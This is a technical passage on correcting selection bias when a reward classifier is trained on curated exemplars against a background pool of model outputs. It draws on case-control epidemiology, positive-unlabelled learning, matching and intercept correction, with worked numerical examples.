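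*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) uses diagrams of this kind to identify which outside data can repair a biased experiment. In its example, half of all patients are severely ill, but a drug trial enrols 70% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones, so 70% of its patients are severely ill. If severity is the only link between enrolment and recovery, researchers can estimate the drug's effect separately for severe and mild cases, then average the two estimates equally. To do this, they need to know how ill each trial patient is and what share of all patients are severely ill.

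### Drawing a more even sample

Before anyone picks exemplars, the developer can write down a sampling frame, which lists the eligible outputs. The developer should also record where the outputs came from, which prompts and dates they cover, which filters had already run, and how many outputs the curators examined. This makes it possible to estimate e(x) later, though it does not remove bias.

*Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort- and a Case-Control Study* shows the value of such records by re-examining the link between Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine, and the sleep disorder narcolepsy. The study included 59 people with narcolepsy, a participation rate of 71%, and 59% of them were vaccinated. The analysts assumed that between 30% and 59% of those who did not take part were vaccinated. Vaccinated cases were therefore between 1 and 1.4 times as likely to take part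 as unvaccinated ones, so uneven participation among cases could have inflated the odds ratio by a factor of 1.4 at most. The analysts had no reported participation rate for controls and considered their chance of selection very uncertain. A developer can set similar bounds. If curators cannot plausibly have favoured headings more than threefold, that favouring alone cannot explain a weight above 1.10.

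A stricter method is for graders to judge every output in a random batch and for the developer to draw exemplars by lot from those that pass. Selection is then completely at random by construction, at least with respect to what the graders count as good. This method requires a lot of grading. To get 500 exemplars, graders must judge about 25,000 outputs if the base rate is 2%, or 1,250 if it is 40%.

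Stratified quotas take less work. The developer fixes how many exemplars have a feature and how many don't, and curators fill each group. Within a group, curators must still pick without regard to other features. The quota must also match the feature's share among *good* outputs. In the headings example that share is half, so a 50:50 quota removes the selection term. The same quota would be wrong for citing a source, because 60% of good outputs do so in the worked table. It would lower the odds among exemplars from 1.5 to 1, and the clean-pool odds ratio from 6 to 4. A quota that matched the background pool would be worse, because it would erase the feature's weight. Quotas also correct only for the features the developer thinks of, and even ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 groups to fill.

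### Weighting exemplars that already exist

A developer who inherits a curated set can weight its exemplars. Bekker and colleagues reason that an exemplar with selection chance e(x) stands for 1/e(x) good outputs, most of which the curators passed over. In the headings example, each of the 75 exemplars with headings counts as 1/0.15 outputs and each of the 25 others as 1/0.05. Each group then adds up to 500, as it should. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because a quarter of the exemplars now carry half the weight. The 100 exemplars are equivalent to 75 unweighted ones by the usual formula, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

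Underestimating e(x) is worse than overestimating it. Bekker and colleagues show that each good output contributes a bias proportional to 1 − e/ê, where ê is the estimate. If the true chance is 5%, this factor is 0.8 for an estimate of 25% but −4 for an estimate of 1%. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rescales the weights to add up to one, which reduces the harm when all the estimates err in the same direction. With uneven labels, adding these weights to nnPU raised its accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits, but only from 69.2% to 69.4% on Alzheimer's disease data.

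We cannot estimate e(x) from the exemplars and the pool alone. Imagined with a clean pool, two different situations produce exactly the same data. In one, headings don't affect quality, but curators are three times as likely to pick a good example if it has them. In the other, curators have no preference, but headings triple the odds that an example is good. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) show in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many combinations of selection chance and quality fit such data perfectly.

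The most direct solution is to grade a random sample of outputs. If half of the good outputs in it use headings and 75% of the exemplars do, then good outputs with headings were three times as likely to be chosen as those without (0.75/0.5 against 0.25/0.5). This ratio is enough to calculate the weights. *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* likewise finds that weighting can correct the odds ratio of a feature that affects both participation and disease, provided that researchers have reference data on the population. In its example, the unweighted analysis suggested that people with a middle level of schooling had a lower risk than those with a high level, and weighting moved the estimate towards no difference.

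### Methods for biased positives

Before correcting anything, a developer may want to test whether selection was completely at random. The test by Teisseyre and colleagues applies when curators pick exemplars out of a batch. It needs the base rate to estimate how many outputs in the batch are good. A classifier trained to tell exemplars from the rest ranks the remaining outputs, and the test adds the highest-ranked ones to the exemplars until the group reaches that number. It then draws many random sets of "exemplars" from this group. If the real exemplars differ from the group more than nearly all the random sets do, the test rejects the assumption of random selection. But the test could miss a strong preference for headings, because the classifier would also rank outputs with headings too highly, and the comparison group would share the curators' bias.

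Testing for selection bias is worthwhile because needless correction can reduce accuracy and take longer. When selection was even, a method that allowed for bias had 71.8% accuracy on one set of photographs, compared with 81.0% for a simpler method, and took about five times as long.

Leaving the classifier uncorrected is safe only under a demanding condition. Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* that a classifier treating every unpicked output as bad still sorts outputs correctly if e(x) is at least 1/(2 · P(good|x)) for every output that is more likely good than not. If an output has a 60% chance of being good, the probability that curators would pick it when it is good must be at least 83%. Even for the most obvious successes, that probability must be at least 50%. A few hundred exemplars from an archive of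 many thousands of good outputs fall far short of these rates.

Other methods replace the graded sample with an assumption about how curators pick. Bekker and colleagues assume that selection depends on fewer features than quality does. Their algorithm alternates between fitting a model of quality and fitting a simpler model of selection until both converge. The assumption is reasonable if curators chose the exemplars by a crude rule, such as a minimum number of upvotes, but doubtful if they read whole answers, because anything that affects quality may then also affect their choice.

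Gerych and colleagues offer two alternative assumptions. The first is that an output's features fully determine whether it is good. That may hold for code that passes or fails its tests, but a developer could then use the tests as the reward. The second is that e(x) is proportional to P(good|x), as when curators pick striking successes. The square root of the classifier's probability is then proportional to P(good|x). In an experiment on Yelp reviews, the average error in e(x) was 0.04 when selection followed the second assumption and 0.18 when it followed an arbitrary pattern.

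Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, aim only to rank outputs by quality. Methods of this kind assume that an output more likely to be good is also more likely to become an exemplar. The headings example breaks this assumption. An output with headings and a 40% chance of being good has a 0.15 × 0.4 = 6% chance of becoming an exemplar, while one without headings and a 60% chance of being good has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance. The worse output ranks higher, so no single cut-off on the score can accept the better one and reject the worse.

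That also limits what a better threshold can do for a reward. In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating e(x) by making a more general assumption about selection than several common ones. They report better predictions and shorter running times than existing methods. A curated set may meet the more general assumption more easily, but calibrating a threshold improves yes-or-no decisions, whereas a reward uses the whole score. Moving the threshold does not change the 1.10 for headings.

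*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) describes a two-step method that allows the exemplars to look nothing like the good outputs the classifier will later score. The method needs an unlabelled set from the exemplars' source, another from the target population, and the base rate of good outputs in each. It also assumes that bad outputs look the same in both. The first step uses the exemplars to identify bad outputs in the source set. The second trains the classifier to recognise good outputs in the target population by how they differ from those bad ones.

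Exemplars written by people rarely meet the last condition, because people's bad answers differ from a language model's. Exemplars from an earlier version of the same policy might meet it. The method also assumes that the exemplars represent the good outputs in their source, so it can correct for a change of source but not for curators' preference for headings within that source. That preference would need one of the other corrections first.

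### Exemplars that are not good

All these methods assume that every exemplar is good, but curators make mistakes. If a share d of the exemplars are bad and resemble ordinary bad outputs, a classifier with a clean pool estimates (1 − d) · r + d instead of the true density ratio r, and this estimate is never below d. With 10% bad exemplars and sets of equal size, D(x) is at least 0.09 even for an output that is certain to be bad.

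Random mistakes do limited damage. In the worked table, 10% bad exemplars lower the share that cite a source from 60% to 56%, and the odds ratio from 6 to 5.1. Mistakes that share a feature can do more. Suppose the bad exemplars all got past the curators because they cite sources that look convincing but do not support the answer. The share then rises to 64% and the odds ratio to 7.1, so the reward favours the feature that misled the curators.

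Jain, White and Radivojac (2016) developed a method to estimate the share of bad exemplars together with the base rate. It treats the exemplars and the pool as mixtures of the same two groups, good and bad outputs. The method therefore requires bad exemplars to look like ordinary bad outputs, which is unlikely if they were good enough to fool a curator.

Regrading avoids that assumption. The developer mixes 100 randomly chosen exemplars with ordinary policy outputs and gives them to graders who don't know which are which. If 10 of the 100 exemplars fail, the share of bad ones in the whole set is probably between 5% and 18%. The graders need more time than the original curators had, or better tools, such as a way to look up each cited source. Otherwise they will miss the same mistakes.

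## Choosing the background pool

A classifier learns whatever separates its two training sets, so a badly chosen background pool can teach it to reward something other than quality, even if every exemplar is good and curators picked them at random.

### The study-base principle

Epidemiologists choose controls by the rule that cases and controls should represent the same study base, meaning the people who would have entered the study as cases had they fallen ill (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992, *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles*). In a study of patients at one hospital, the base is everyone whom that hospital would have diagnosed if they had fallen ill. It doesn't have to resemble the general population. Breslow, in *Case-Control Studies*, suggests finding the base by planning the ideal cohort study, as if money were unlimited, and then treating the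 case-control study as a sample from that cohort.

In a case-control study of male infertility, for example, infertile men become cases only if they are trying to have children and see a doctor about it. If the controls include men who would never see a doctor, anything associated with seeing doctors will look like a cause of infertility.

For a reward, the question is whether a background output would have been eligible as an exemplar if it had been good. Answers from the same policy, to the same prompts and through the same filters, pass this test. Several common shortcuts fail it:

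- **One-sided filters.** Wacholder and colleagues accept any exclusion rule that applies equally to cases and controls, and reject one that applies to only one group. A developer who deletes answers of over 1,000 words from the pool, but keeps long exemplars, trains a reward for length.
- **Convenient rejects.** Hospital patients with another disease can serve as controls only if the exposure has nothing to do with why they were admitted. Answers that users reported as bad are easy to collect, but if users mostly report rudeness, the classifier will mostly learn politeness.
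- **Unequal cleaning.** Investigators should measure exposures as accurately in controls as in cases. If an editor corrected the exemplars' typos and nobody corrected the pool's, typos will separate the two sets.

A pool from outside the base can still work for some features. For example, Wacholder and colleagues say that a study of blood groups in men can use women as controls if blood groups are equally common in both sexes. The developer would have to defend a similar assumption for each feature, which is hard when a neural network can use any feature of the text.

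### Human exemplars against model outputs

Specialists' answers set against a policy's answers fail the test outright, because no policy answer, however good, could have entered a collection of specialists' work. Write p_H(x|good) for how common output x is among people's good answers, and p_M(x|good) for how common it is among the policy's good answers. The classifier's logit is then

s(x) = ln[p_M(x|good) / b(x)] + ln[p_H(x|good) / p_M(x|good)] + ln(n1/n0)

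The developer wants the first term. The middle term measures how much more typical x is of good human writing than of good model writing, so it reflects who wrote the text rather than how good it is. Like the selection term for biased curators, this term remains after any correction to the intercept.

Suppose specialists use contractions such as "don't" in 60% of their good answers, while the policy uses them in 20% of its answers, good or bad. The odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so contractions get an odds ratio of 6 and a weight of 1.79. Citing a source gets the same weight in the worked table with a clean pool.

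Sometimes the developer wants this, as in adversarial imitation learning, where copying the expert's style is part of the aim. But such a classifier may learn little about correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Right in the Right Way*, 2026) trained models to repair faulty Python programs, using human repairs as exemplars. When the classifier's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its repairs were no more likely to work. Their full method, VARL, which also requires repairs to pass unit tests, raised the share of working repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

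In a second experiment, on short stories, a classifier given the full text relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues then gave the classifier only a language model's brief description of each story's plot, style and tone. Training became steadier, and the judge scored the stories higher.

A classifier can also separate two models' outputs well and still be of little use for ranking one model's answers. Wiliński and colleagues trained PARED classifiers to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. A random exemplar outscored a random background answer 83% of the time for adult readers and 91% for children. But when the classifiers chose the best of 16 answers from the smaller model, a judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. Wiliński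 and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much, and point out that ranking one policy's answers to one prompt is a different task from telling two sources apart.

The most direct remedy is to pick exemplars from the policy's own outputs, if it produces enough good ones. Another is to use the specialists' rejected drafts as the background, so that people wrote both sets. The developer must then assume that whatever distinguishes good human writing from bad also distinguishes the policy's good outputs from its bad ones. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then used its outputs as exemplars and the original model's outputs as the background. These two sets differ less in origin than human writing and model outputs do, although the classifier can still pick up any habit that fine-tuning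 introduced.

### Success examples in robotics

Robotics researchers met the same problem when they tried to specify tasks by example. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, considered a user who provides pictures of finished tasks, such as an open drawer, and no other reward. Write p_U(s) for how often the user visits state s, whether or not the task succeeds there. Bayes' rule gives

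P(success|s) = P(success) · p_U(s|success) / p_U(s)

This is the mixed-pool formula, with the user's visits as the pool. The success examples show only p_U(s|success). If a user has two ways of doing a task, you can't tell from the examples which works better unless you also know how often the user tried each. Suppose 80 of 100 examples show a drawer opened by its handle and 20 show one opened by its edge. If the user tried the handle 160 times and the edge 20 times, the handle worked half the time and the edge always worked. If the user instead tried the handle 80 times and the edge 200 times, the handle always worked and the edge worked one time in ten.

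Any method that learns from success examples must therefore assume something about p_U(s). The usual assumption is that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's data, which means that the user and the robot have similar abilities. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier work made this assumption without stating it.

In their example of how this fails, a person puts objects away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly deals with shelves near the ground. Suppose 90% of the success examples show the eye-level shelf, but only 10% of the robot's data do, and the rest of each show a low shelf. Dividing each shelf's share of the success examples by its share of the robot's data gives 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the eye-level shelf and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for the low one. This would make the eye-level shelf look 81 times as likely to count as success, even if the user would be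 equally happy with either and the eye-level shelf is much harder for the robot to reach.

The robot can instead look for the policy that does best under the p_U(s) least favourable to it. If π(s) is how often the policy visits state s and g(s) is how common s is among the examples, the expected success is P(success) times the sum of π(s)g(s)/p_U(s) over all states. This sum is smallest when p_U(s) is proportional to √(π(s)g(s)), where it equals the square of Σ√(π(s)g(s)). The best policy therefore maximises Σ√(π(s)g(s)), which is the same as minimising the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√π(s) − √g(s))². If the robot can reach every state, the solution is π = g.

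The worst-case robot therefore aims to use the eye-level shelf 90% of the time and the low one 10%. It tries to reach many of the examples instead of only the easiest, so it still does reasonably well if some are mislabelled. However, it copies the user's habits without learning which outcomes are better. For a language model, the same objective would raise the share of answers with contractions to the specialists' 60% and no further, whereas a fixed reward of 1.79 per answer with contractions would keep pushing that share up.

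The method that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed, recursive classification of examples, starts from the usual assumption. Its classifier C estimates whether an action will lead to success later on, so the robot needs no separate reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts and stores what happened.
2. The classifier trains on the success examples with the label 1.
3. It also trains on ordinary moments from the stored data. The label for each comes from the classifier's own prediction one step later. If w is the odds C/(1 − C) at that next step, the label is γw/(1 + γw), where γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later success.
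4. The policy shifts towards actions that the classifier scores highly.

Step 3 passes information from the finished task back to the actions that led to it. Because ordinary moments form a mixed pool, the odds C/(1 − C), not C, estimate the probability of future success.

With 200 success examples per task, the method beat all the earlier ones on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It was the only one to make any progress at hammering a nail or picking objects from a bin. It also worked in some cases where the assumption about the user was false. However, the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a score can guide a policy well without reliably estimating how often the policy succeeds.

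### Matching on the prompt

If most exemplars answer medical questions and most of the pool answers coding questions, the classifier will learn to detect medical vocabulary. The developer can prevent this by using the policy's answer to the same prompt as each exemplar's matched control.

In medicine, matching usually improves precision only slightly unless the matched factor is a strong confounder, meaning one closely tied to both the exposure and the disease (Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues, 1992, *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options*). A prompt is a very strong confounder because it determines much of an answer's content and how likely the policy is to answer well. Wacholder and colleagues also say that researchers should match only on factors whose own effect they don't want to study. Prompts meet this condition because a policy doesn't choose them and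 so needs no reward for them.

Matched data call for a different likelihood. Let x stand for an answer together with its prompt, and suppose that for prompt j the log of the density ratio is a_j + r(x). The constant a_j belongs to the prompt, and r(x) is the score the developer wants. Take two answers to prompt j, x1 and x2, one of them an exemplar and the other a control. Each possible assignment has a likelihood equal to the exemplar density of one answer times the pool density of the other. Dividing both likelihoods by the pool densities of x1 and x2 gives

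P(x1 is the exemplar) = exp(a_j + r(x1)) / [exp(a_j + r(x1)) + exp(a_j + r(x2))]

The factor exp(a_j) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

P(x1 is the exemplar) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x1) − r(x2)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, so training on the negative logarithm of this probability is the same as training an ordinary preference reward model on pairs in which the exemplar always wins. With M controls per prompt, the same steps give a softmax, exp(r(x1)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all M + 1 answers. The derivation works for both clean and mixed pools, but r(x) follows the log-odds of being good with a clean pool and the log-probability of being good with a mixed one.

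Because a_j cancels, adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Scores can therefore rank answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts. Suppose that with a clean pool, an answer with r = 0 has an 80% chance of being good on an easy prompt and a 2% chance on a hard one. An answer with r = 2 then has a 97% chance on the easy prompt and a 13% chance on the hard one. This doesn't affect a training algorithm that compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. But a filter that keeps every answer above a fixed score, such as r = 1, would keep the hard-prompt answer with a 13% chance of being good and discard the easy-prompt answer with an 80% chance.

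An ordinary classifier that learns a separate constant for every prompt exaggerates the weights. For a single pair, the best-fitting constant is −[r(x1) + r(x2)]/2, so the exemplar's logit is only half of r(x1) − r(x2). To fit the data as well as the paired model does, the classifier must double the gap, so it estimates an odds ratio of 6 as 36. A network that memorises its training prompts could make a similar error, which the pairwise loss avoids.

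Wiliński and colleagues also trained a model on matched pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses the pairwise loss but computes the score from the policy's probabilities. When DPO started from the original model, the trained model's answers won 46.9% of comparisons with the original's, no better than chance. When fine-tuning on the exemplars came first, the win rate was 82.0%, compared with 85.8% for PARED. The loss alone may not explain the difference, because DPO worked on raw text and PARED on eight chosen features.

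### Matching on too much

The same cancellation removes any other feature the developer matches on. If every control is as long as its exemplar, length adds the same amount to r(x1) and r(x2), so the data contain no information about its effect. A developer who considers length a nuisance might want this, but the reward may still depend on length because the training data don't determine its weight. In a simple model, a penalty on large weights would set that weight to zero, but a neural network's reward could still vary with length in any way.

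Wacholder and colleagues use the word "overmatching" for matching that does more harm than good. Matching can cause bias when the matched factor lies on the path from exposure to disease. For example, oestrogen treatment can make the womb lining overgrow, which can lead to cancer. A study that matches on overgrowth will underestimate the risk from oestrogen, because it compares only women with the same degree of overgrowth. Similarly, if checking calculations improves answers by removing errors, and each control is matched to its exemplar on the number of errors, the classifier will put little or no weight on checking.

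Overmatching can also waste data without causing bias. Wacholder and colleagues cite the example of matching on yellow fingers in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Yellow fingers don't cause cancer, but nearly everyone who has them smokes, so few matched pairs would differ in smoking.

Only pairs that differ in a feature contribute to the estimate of its odds ratio. In the worked table, 60% of exemplars and 20% of clean controls cite a source. Among 500 random pairs, about 240 have a source only in the exemplar and 40 only in the control, so the odds ratio is 240/40 = 6, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 8.4. If the developer also matched on whether an answer ends with a reference list, perhaps only 28 pairs would still differ, 24 one way and 4 the other. The estimate would still be 6, but the interval would widen to between 2.1 and 17.

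No later analysis can undo overmatching in the design, so the developer should keep a record of the answers that matching excluded, with their features. Wacholder and colleagues point out that this information makes it possible to estimate the effect of the matched factor after all.

### How many background outputs

For a fixed set of exemplars, more background outputs always help, but by less and less. Suppose a feature has no effect, so that it has the same variance v among exemplars and in the pool. With M controls per exemplar, the difference between the two averages has variance

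v/n1 + v/(M · n1) = (v/n1) · (M + 1)/M

An unlimited pool would reduce the variance to v/n1. Precision is one divided by the variance, so M controls per exemplar give M/(M + 1) of the precision of an unlimited pool. One control gives 50%, and four give 80%. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* notes that a fifth control adds only 4% to the precision achieved with four, which is why medical researchers often stop at four.

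The rule is less reliable for strong effects and rare features. The table below applies the usual formula for the variance of a log odds ratio to three scenarios. In the third, a feature occurs in 20% of exemplars but only 2% of the pool.

| Controls per exemplar | No effect | Citing a source (60% against 20%) | Rare feature (20% against 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 33% |
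| 10 | 91% | 87% | 55% |
| 20 | 95% | 93% | 71% |

With few controls, hardly any of them have a rare feature, so its frequency in the pool remains very uncertain. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, give another reason to use more than four controls per case. The traditional advice to stop at four assumes that researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. Genetic studies test up to millions of associations, so they set much stricter limits, and extra controls add more statistical power under those limits. A developer who screens thousands of features for shortcuts is in a similar position. Sampling another answer from a policy usually costs little, unlike recruiting another patient, so developers can often afford ten or twenty controls per exemplar.

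Even an unlimited pool cannot make up for a shortage of exemplars. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that when cases are rare, precision depends on the number of cases, not the total amount of data. In one simulation, the data grew from 1,000 to a million observations, while the expected number of cases rose only from 20 to 160. The squared error of the estimated weight fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold growth in cases. By the M/(M + 1) rule, replacing four controls per exemplar with an unlimited pool adds 25% to the precision. A developer with 500 exemplars can get the same gain by adding 125 more, each with four controls.

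Copying exemplars to balance the two sets adds no information, and Wang showed that it can lose some. If each exemplar appears once plus a random number of extra times that averages one, the variance of the weights rises by 25%.

One pool can also serve several sets of exemplars, such as one set for each audience. Wacholder and colleagues note that this saves effort and helps check the controls. If a feature gets an unexpectedly large weight in every comparison, the pool is probably unusual in that respect.

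### Hard negatives and local case-control sampling

In the background pool, a polished but wrong answer helps a classifier learn the boundary between good and bad outputs, while a page of gibberish adds almost nothing. Machine-learning engineers call background examples that resemble the positives "hard negatives" and often collect them deliberately.

Choosing hard negatives makes selection depend on the features, which distorts the score just as uneven sampling of controls distorted the odds ratio in Breslow and Day's example. If the pool contains both good and bad outputs, the hard negatives will also include a large share of the good ones. When background output x is kept with probability h(x), the logit changes by −ln h(x), up to a constant. A developer who knows h(x) can correct this by adding ln h(x) to the logit.

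Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, built a complete method on this correction:

1. Fit a rough pilot model that gives each output a probability p̃(x) of being an exemplar.
2. Keep each exemplar with probability 1 − p̃(x) and each background output with probability p̃(x). Most of the outputs that remain have labels that the pilot found surprising.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these outputs, then add the pilot's intercept and weights to the new ones.

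Step 3 works because the sampling keeps exemplars like x at (1 − p̃)/p̃ times the rate of background outputs like x. The logarithm of this ratio is the negative of the pilot's logit, so the sampling subtracts the pilot's logit and the last step adds it back.

The method can be applied to all 100,000 outputs in the worked example, with the good ones as exemplars and a pilot that is exactly right. Among outputs that cite a source, p̃ is 5.8%, and the method keeps about 1,131 of the 1,200 exemplars and 1,131 of the 19,600 others. Among the rest, it keeps about 792 exemplars and 792 others. The new regression gives an intercept and a weight of zero, and adding the pilot's coefficients back gives the correct intercept of −4.58 and weight of 1.79. If the pilot had instead given every output the same 2%, the method would have drawn an ordinary case-control sample, and the new regression would have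 estimated the full weight of 1.79 without any contribution from the pilot.

If the model is correct and the pilot is accurate and independent of the data, the variance is exactly twice that of a regression on the full data set, even though the sample may be a tiny part of it. Multiplying each example's chance of being kept by a constant c, with suitable weights, reduces the factor of two to 1 + 1/c. With c = 5, the sample is about three times as large and the variance is 20% above that of the full-data regression.

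The method also addresses a weakness of ordinary case-control sampling, which preserves the weights only if the logistic model is correct. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented rare disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, and a tenth has a family history of the disease. Oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1 for people with a family history and lowers them from −5 to −10 for everyone else. A regression without an interaction term must give oatmeal a single weight. That weight is 1.4 in the full population, which makes oatmeal look harmful, but −0.83 in a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, which makes it look protective.

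The sign changes because logistic regression fits most closely where probabilities are near one half. In the population, only people with a family history have more than a tiny risk, so they determine the weight. Balanced sampling adds about 3.8 to everyone's log-odds, so the much larger group without a family history matters more. A reward model that is too simple could likewise give a feature a positive weight at one ratio of exemplars to background outputs and a negative weight at another. In large samples, local case-control sampling recovers the full-population weight as long as the pilot model does. Fithian and Hastie recommend fitting the pilot to an ordinary case-control sample in which each observation counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

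In a simulation with 50 features and a correct model, ordinary case-control sampling had about 22 times the variance of their method. In another with an incorrect model, it had about 30 times the squared bias. They also tested the method on 350,000 web pages, of which about 60% were spam. Using about a tenth of the pages, it had a little over twice the variance of a fit to the full data. An ordinary case-control sample twice that size had about five times the full-data variance.

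The pilot doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the final one. A developer could use a fast classifier with a few features to search a very large pool, then train a neural network on the outputs that remain, using the pilot's logit for each output as a fixed starting value. Fithian and Hastie warn that their guarantees may not cover this use. If neither the pilot nor the final model is close to correct, some bias can remain.

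## Correcting the intercept

The classifier's logit contains the term ln(n1/n0), which depends only on how many outputs the developer collected. To turn a score into the probability that an output is good, the developer replaces this term with one for the base rate. The calculation takes one line and differs between a clean pool and a mixed one.

### The formula for each pool

With a clean pool, the density ratio is the odds that x is good divided by t/(1 − t). Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula for s(x) gives

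corrected logit = s(x) − ln(n1/n0) + ln[t/(1 − t)]

With a mixed pool, the density ratio is P(good|x)/t, so exp(s) = (n1/n0) · P(good|x)/t. Rearranging gives the probability directly:

P(good|x) = t · (n0/n1) · exp(s)

Suppose the base rate is 2% and a classifier trained on 500 exemplars and 500 background outputs assigns D(x) = 0.9 to an output x. The odds, exp(s), are then 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| | Clean pool of 500 | Mixed pool of 500 | Mixed pool of 5,000 |
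|---|---|---|---|
| D(x) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| exp(s) | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Calculation | odds = 9 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.184 | 0.02 × 1 × 9 | 0.02 × 10 × 0.9 |
| Probability that the output is good | 0.155 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The last column shows the output from the middle column scored against ten times as many background draws. Its raw score falls from 0.9 to 0.47, but its corrected probability stays at 0.18. The two pools of 500 lead to different corrected probabilities because the mixed pool contains some good outputs, which makes a high score harder to get. An output that scores 0.9 against the clean pool would score 0.886 against the mixed one, and the mixed-pool formula would then also give 0.155.

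At a base rate of 2%, using the wrong formula does little harm. At 40%, if the classifier was trained with a mixed pool of equal size, an output with D(x) = 0.7 has a 93% chance of being good, but the clean-pool formula would give 61%. The opposite mistake can give a "probability" above 1. At the same base rate, if the pool was clean and D(x) = 0.9, the mixed-pool formula gives 3.6.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, call the clean-pool formula prior correction. They study wars, which are so rare that only 1,042 of their 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries were at war. They recommend collecting every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then subtracting

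ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the fitted intercept. Here τ is the share of cases in the population (t in the formulas above) and ȳ is their share in the sample, n1/(n1 + n0). Since ȳ/(1 − ȳ) = n1/n0, this is the same as subtracting ln(n1/n0) and adding ln[t/(1 − t)]. In a sample with one peaceful pair for each war, it lowers every logit by 5.67.

According to King and Zeng, epidemiologists usually credit the result to Prentice and Pyke. Econometricians credit a 1977 paper by Charles Manski and Steven Lerman, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. In machine learning, the same kind of adjustment is called logit re-balancing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) states that the adjustment requires the examples within each class to have the same distribution in training and use, though the share of positives may differ.

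Under that condition, a developer can also insert a new base rate. If a stronger policy gives good answers 40% of the time, and its good and bad answers look like the old policy's, a clean-pool score of 0.9 means odds of 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6, or a probability of 86%. With a mixed pool, the developer can't just replace t, because the pool still contains good outputs at the old rate. Instead, the developer converts the old probability of 0.18 to odds (0.22), multiplies by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones, then converts the result back to a probability, which is 88%.

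King and Zeng extend prior correction to neural networks that output a logit, which requires changing only the constant in the last layer. When a score is trained on matched pairs, the pairwise loss cancels this constant, so neither formula applies.

Any error in t makes the corrected probability wrong too. If the developer knows only that t is between 1% and 4%, a clean-pool score of 0.9 could correspond to a probability anywhere from 8% to 27%.

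### Which uses need the correction

Both formulas leave the order of outputs unchanged. A developer who only picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers can skip the correction, and so can one who only reports the AUC, the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. The correction matters when the size of the score has a meaning:

- A threshold needs it. To keep only outputs that are more likely good than not, a filter must require D(x) above 0.98 with the clean pool of 500, or above 0.96 with the mixed one. A cut-off of 0.5 would let in outputs with a 2% chance of being good.
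- A filter that stays in use while the developer retrains the classifier needs it too. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the output in the table passes when the mixed pool has 500 outputs and fails when it has 5,000.
- Anyone who reads a reported score as a probability will otherwise be misled, here by a factor of five or six.
- Expected counts need it because they are sums of probabilities.

In the worked table from the start, the uncorrected classifier gives outputs that cite a source a 75% probability of being good, and the rest 33%. Summed over all 100,000 outputs, these probabilities predict 42,000 good ones. The corrected probabilities, 5.8% and 1.0%, sum to 2,000, which is correct but uninformative because the developer supplied the 2% base rate. The sum is more useful for a subset. In a batch of 1,000 where 600 outputs cite a source, it predicts about 39 good ones.

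Whether the constant affects a policy trained on the score depends on how the developer turns the score into a reward.

### Weighting the two classes

A developer can weight the training examples so that the classes count in their true proportions, instead of shifting the intercept after fitting. With a clean pool, each exemplar gets the weight t/ȳ and each background output gets (1 − t)/(1 − ȳ), where t is the base rate and ȳ is the share of exemplars in the training set. With a base rate of 2% and 500 examples in each class, the weights are 0.04 and 1.96, so the exemplars count as 20 examples and the background outputs as 980.

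If each exemplar has weight a and each background output has weight b, the correction formulas still hold with a · n1 in place of n1 and b · n0 in place of n0. With a mixed pool, weighting each exemplar by t · n0/n1 makes exp(s) equal to P(good|x).

When citing a source is the only feature, weighting the examples and shifting the intercept give exactly the same answer. The weighted odds for outputs that cite a source are (300 × 0.04)/(100 × 1.96) = 0.0612, which matches the population odds. The two methods give different answers when the model has too few parameters to fit every combination of features separately.

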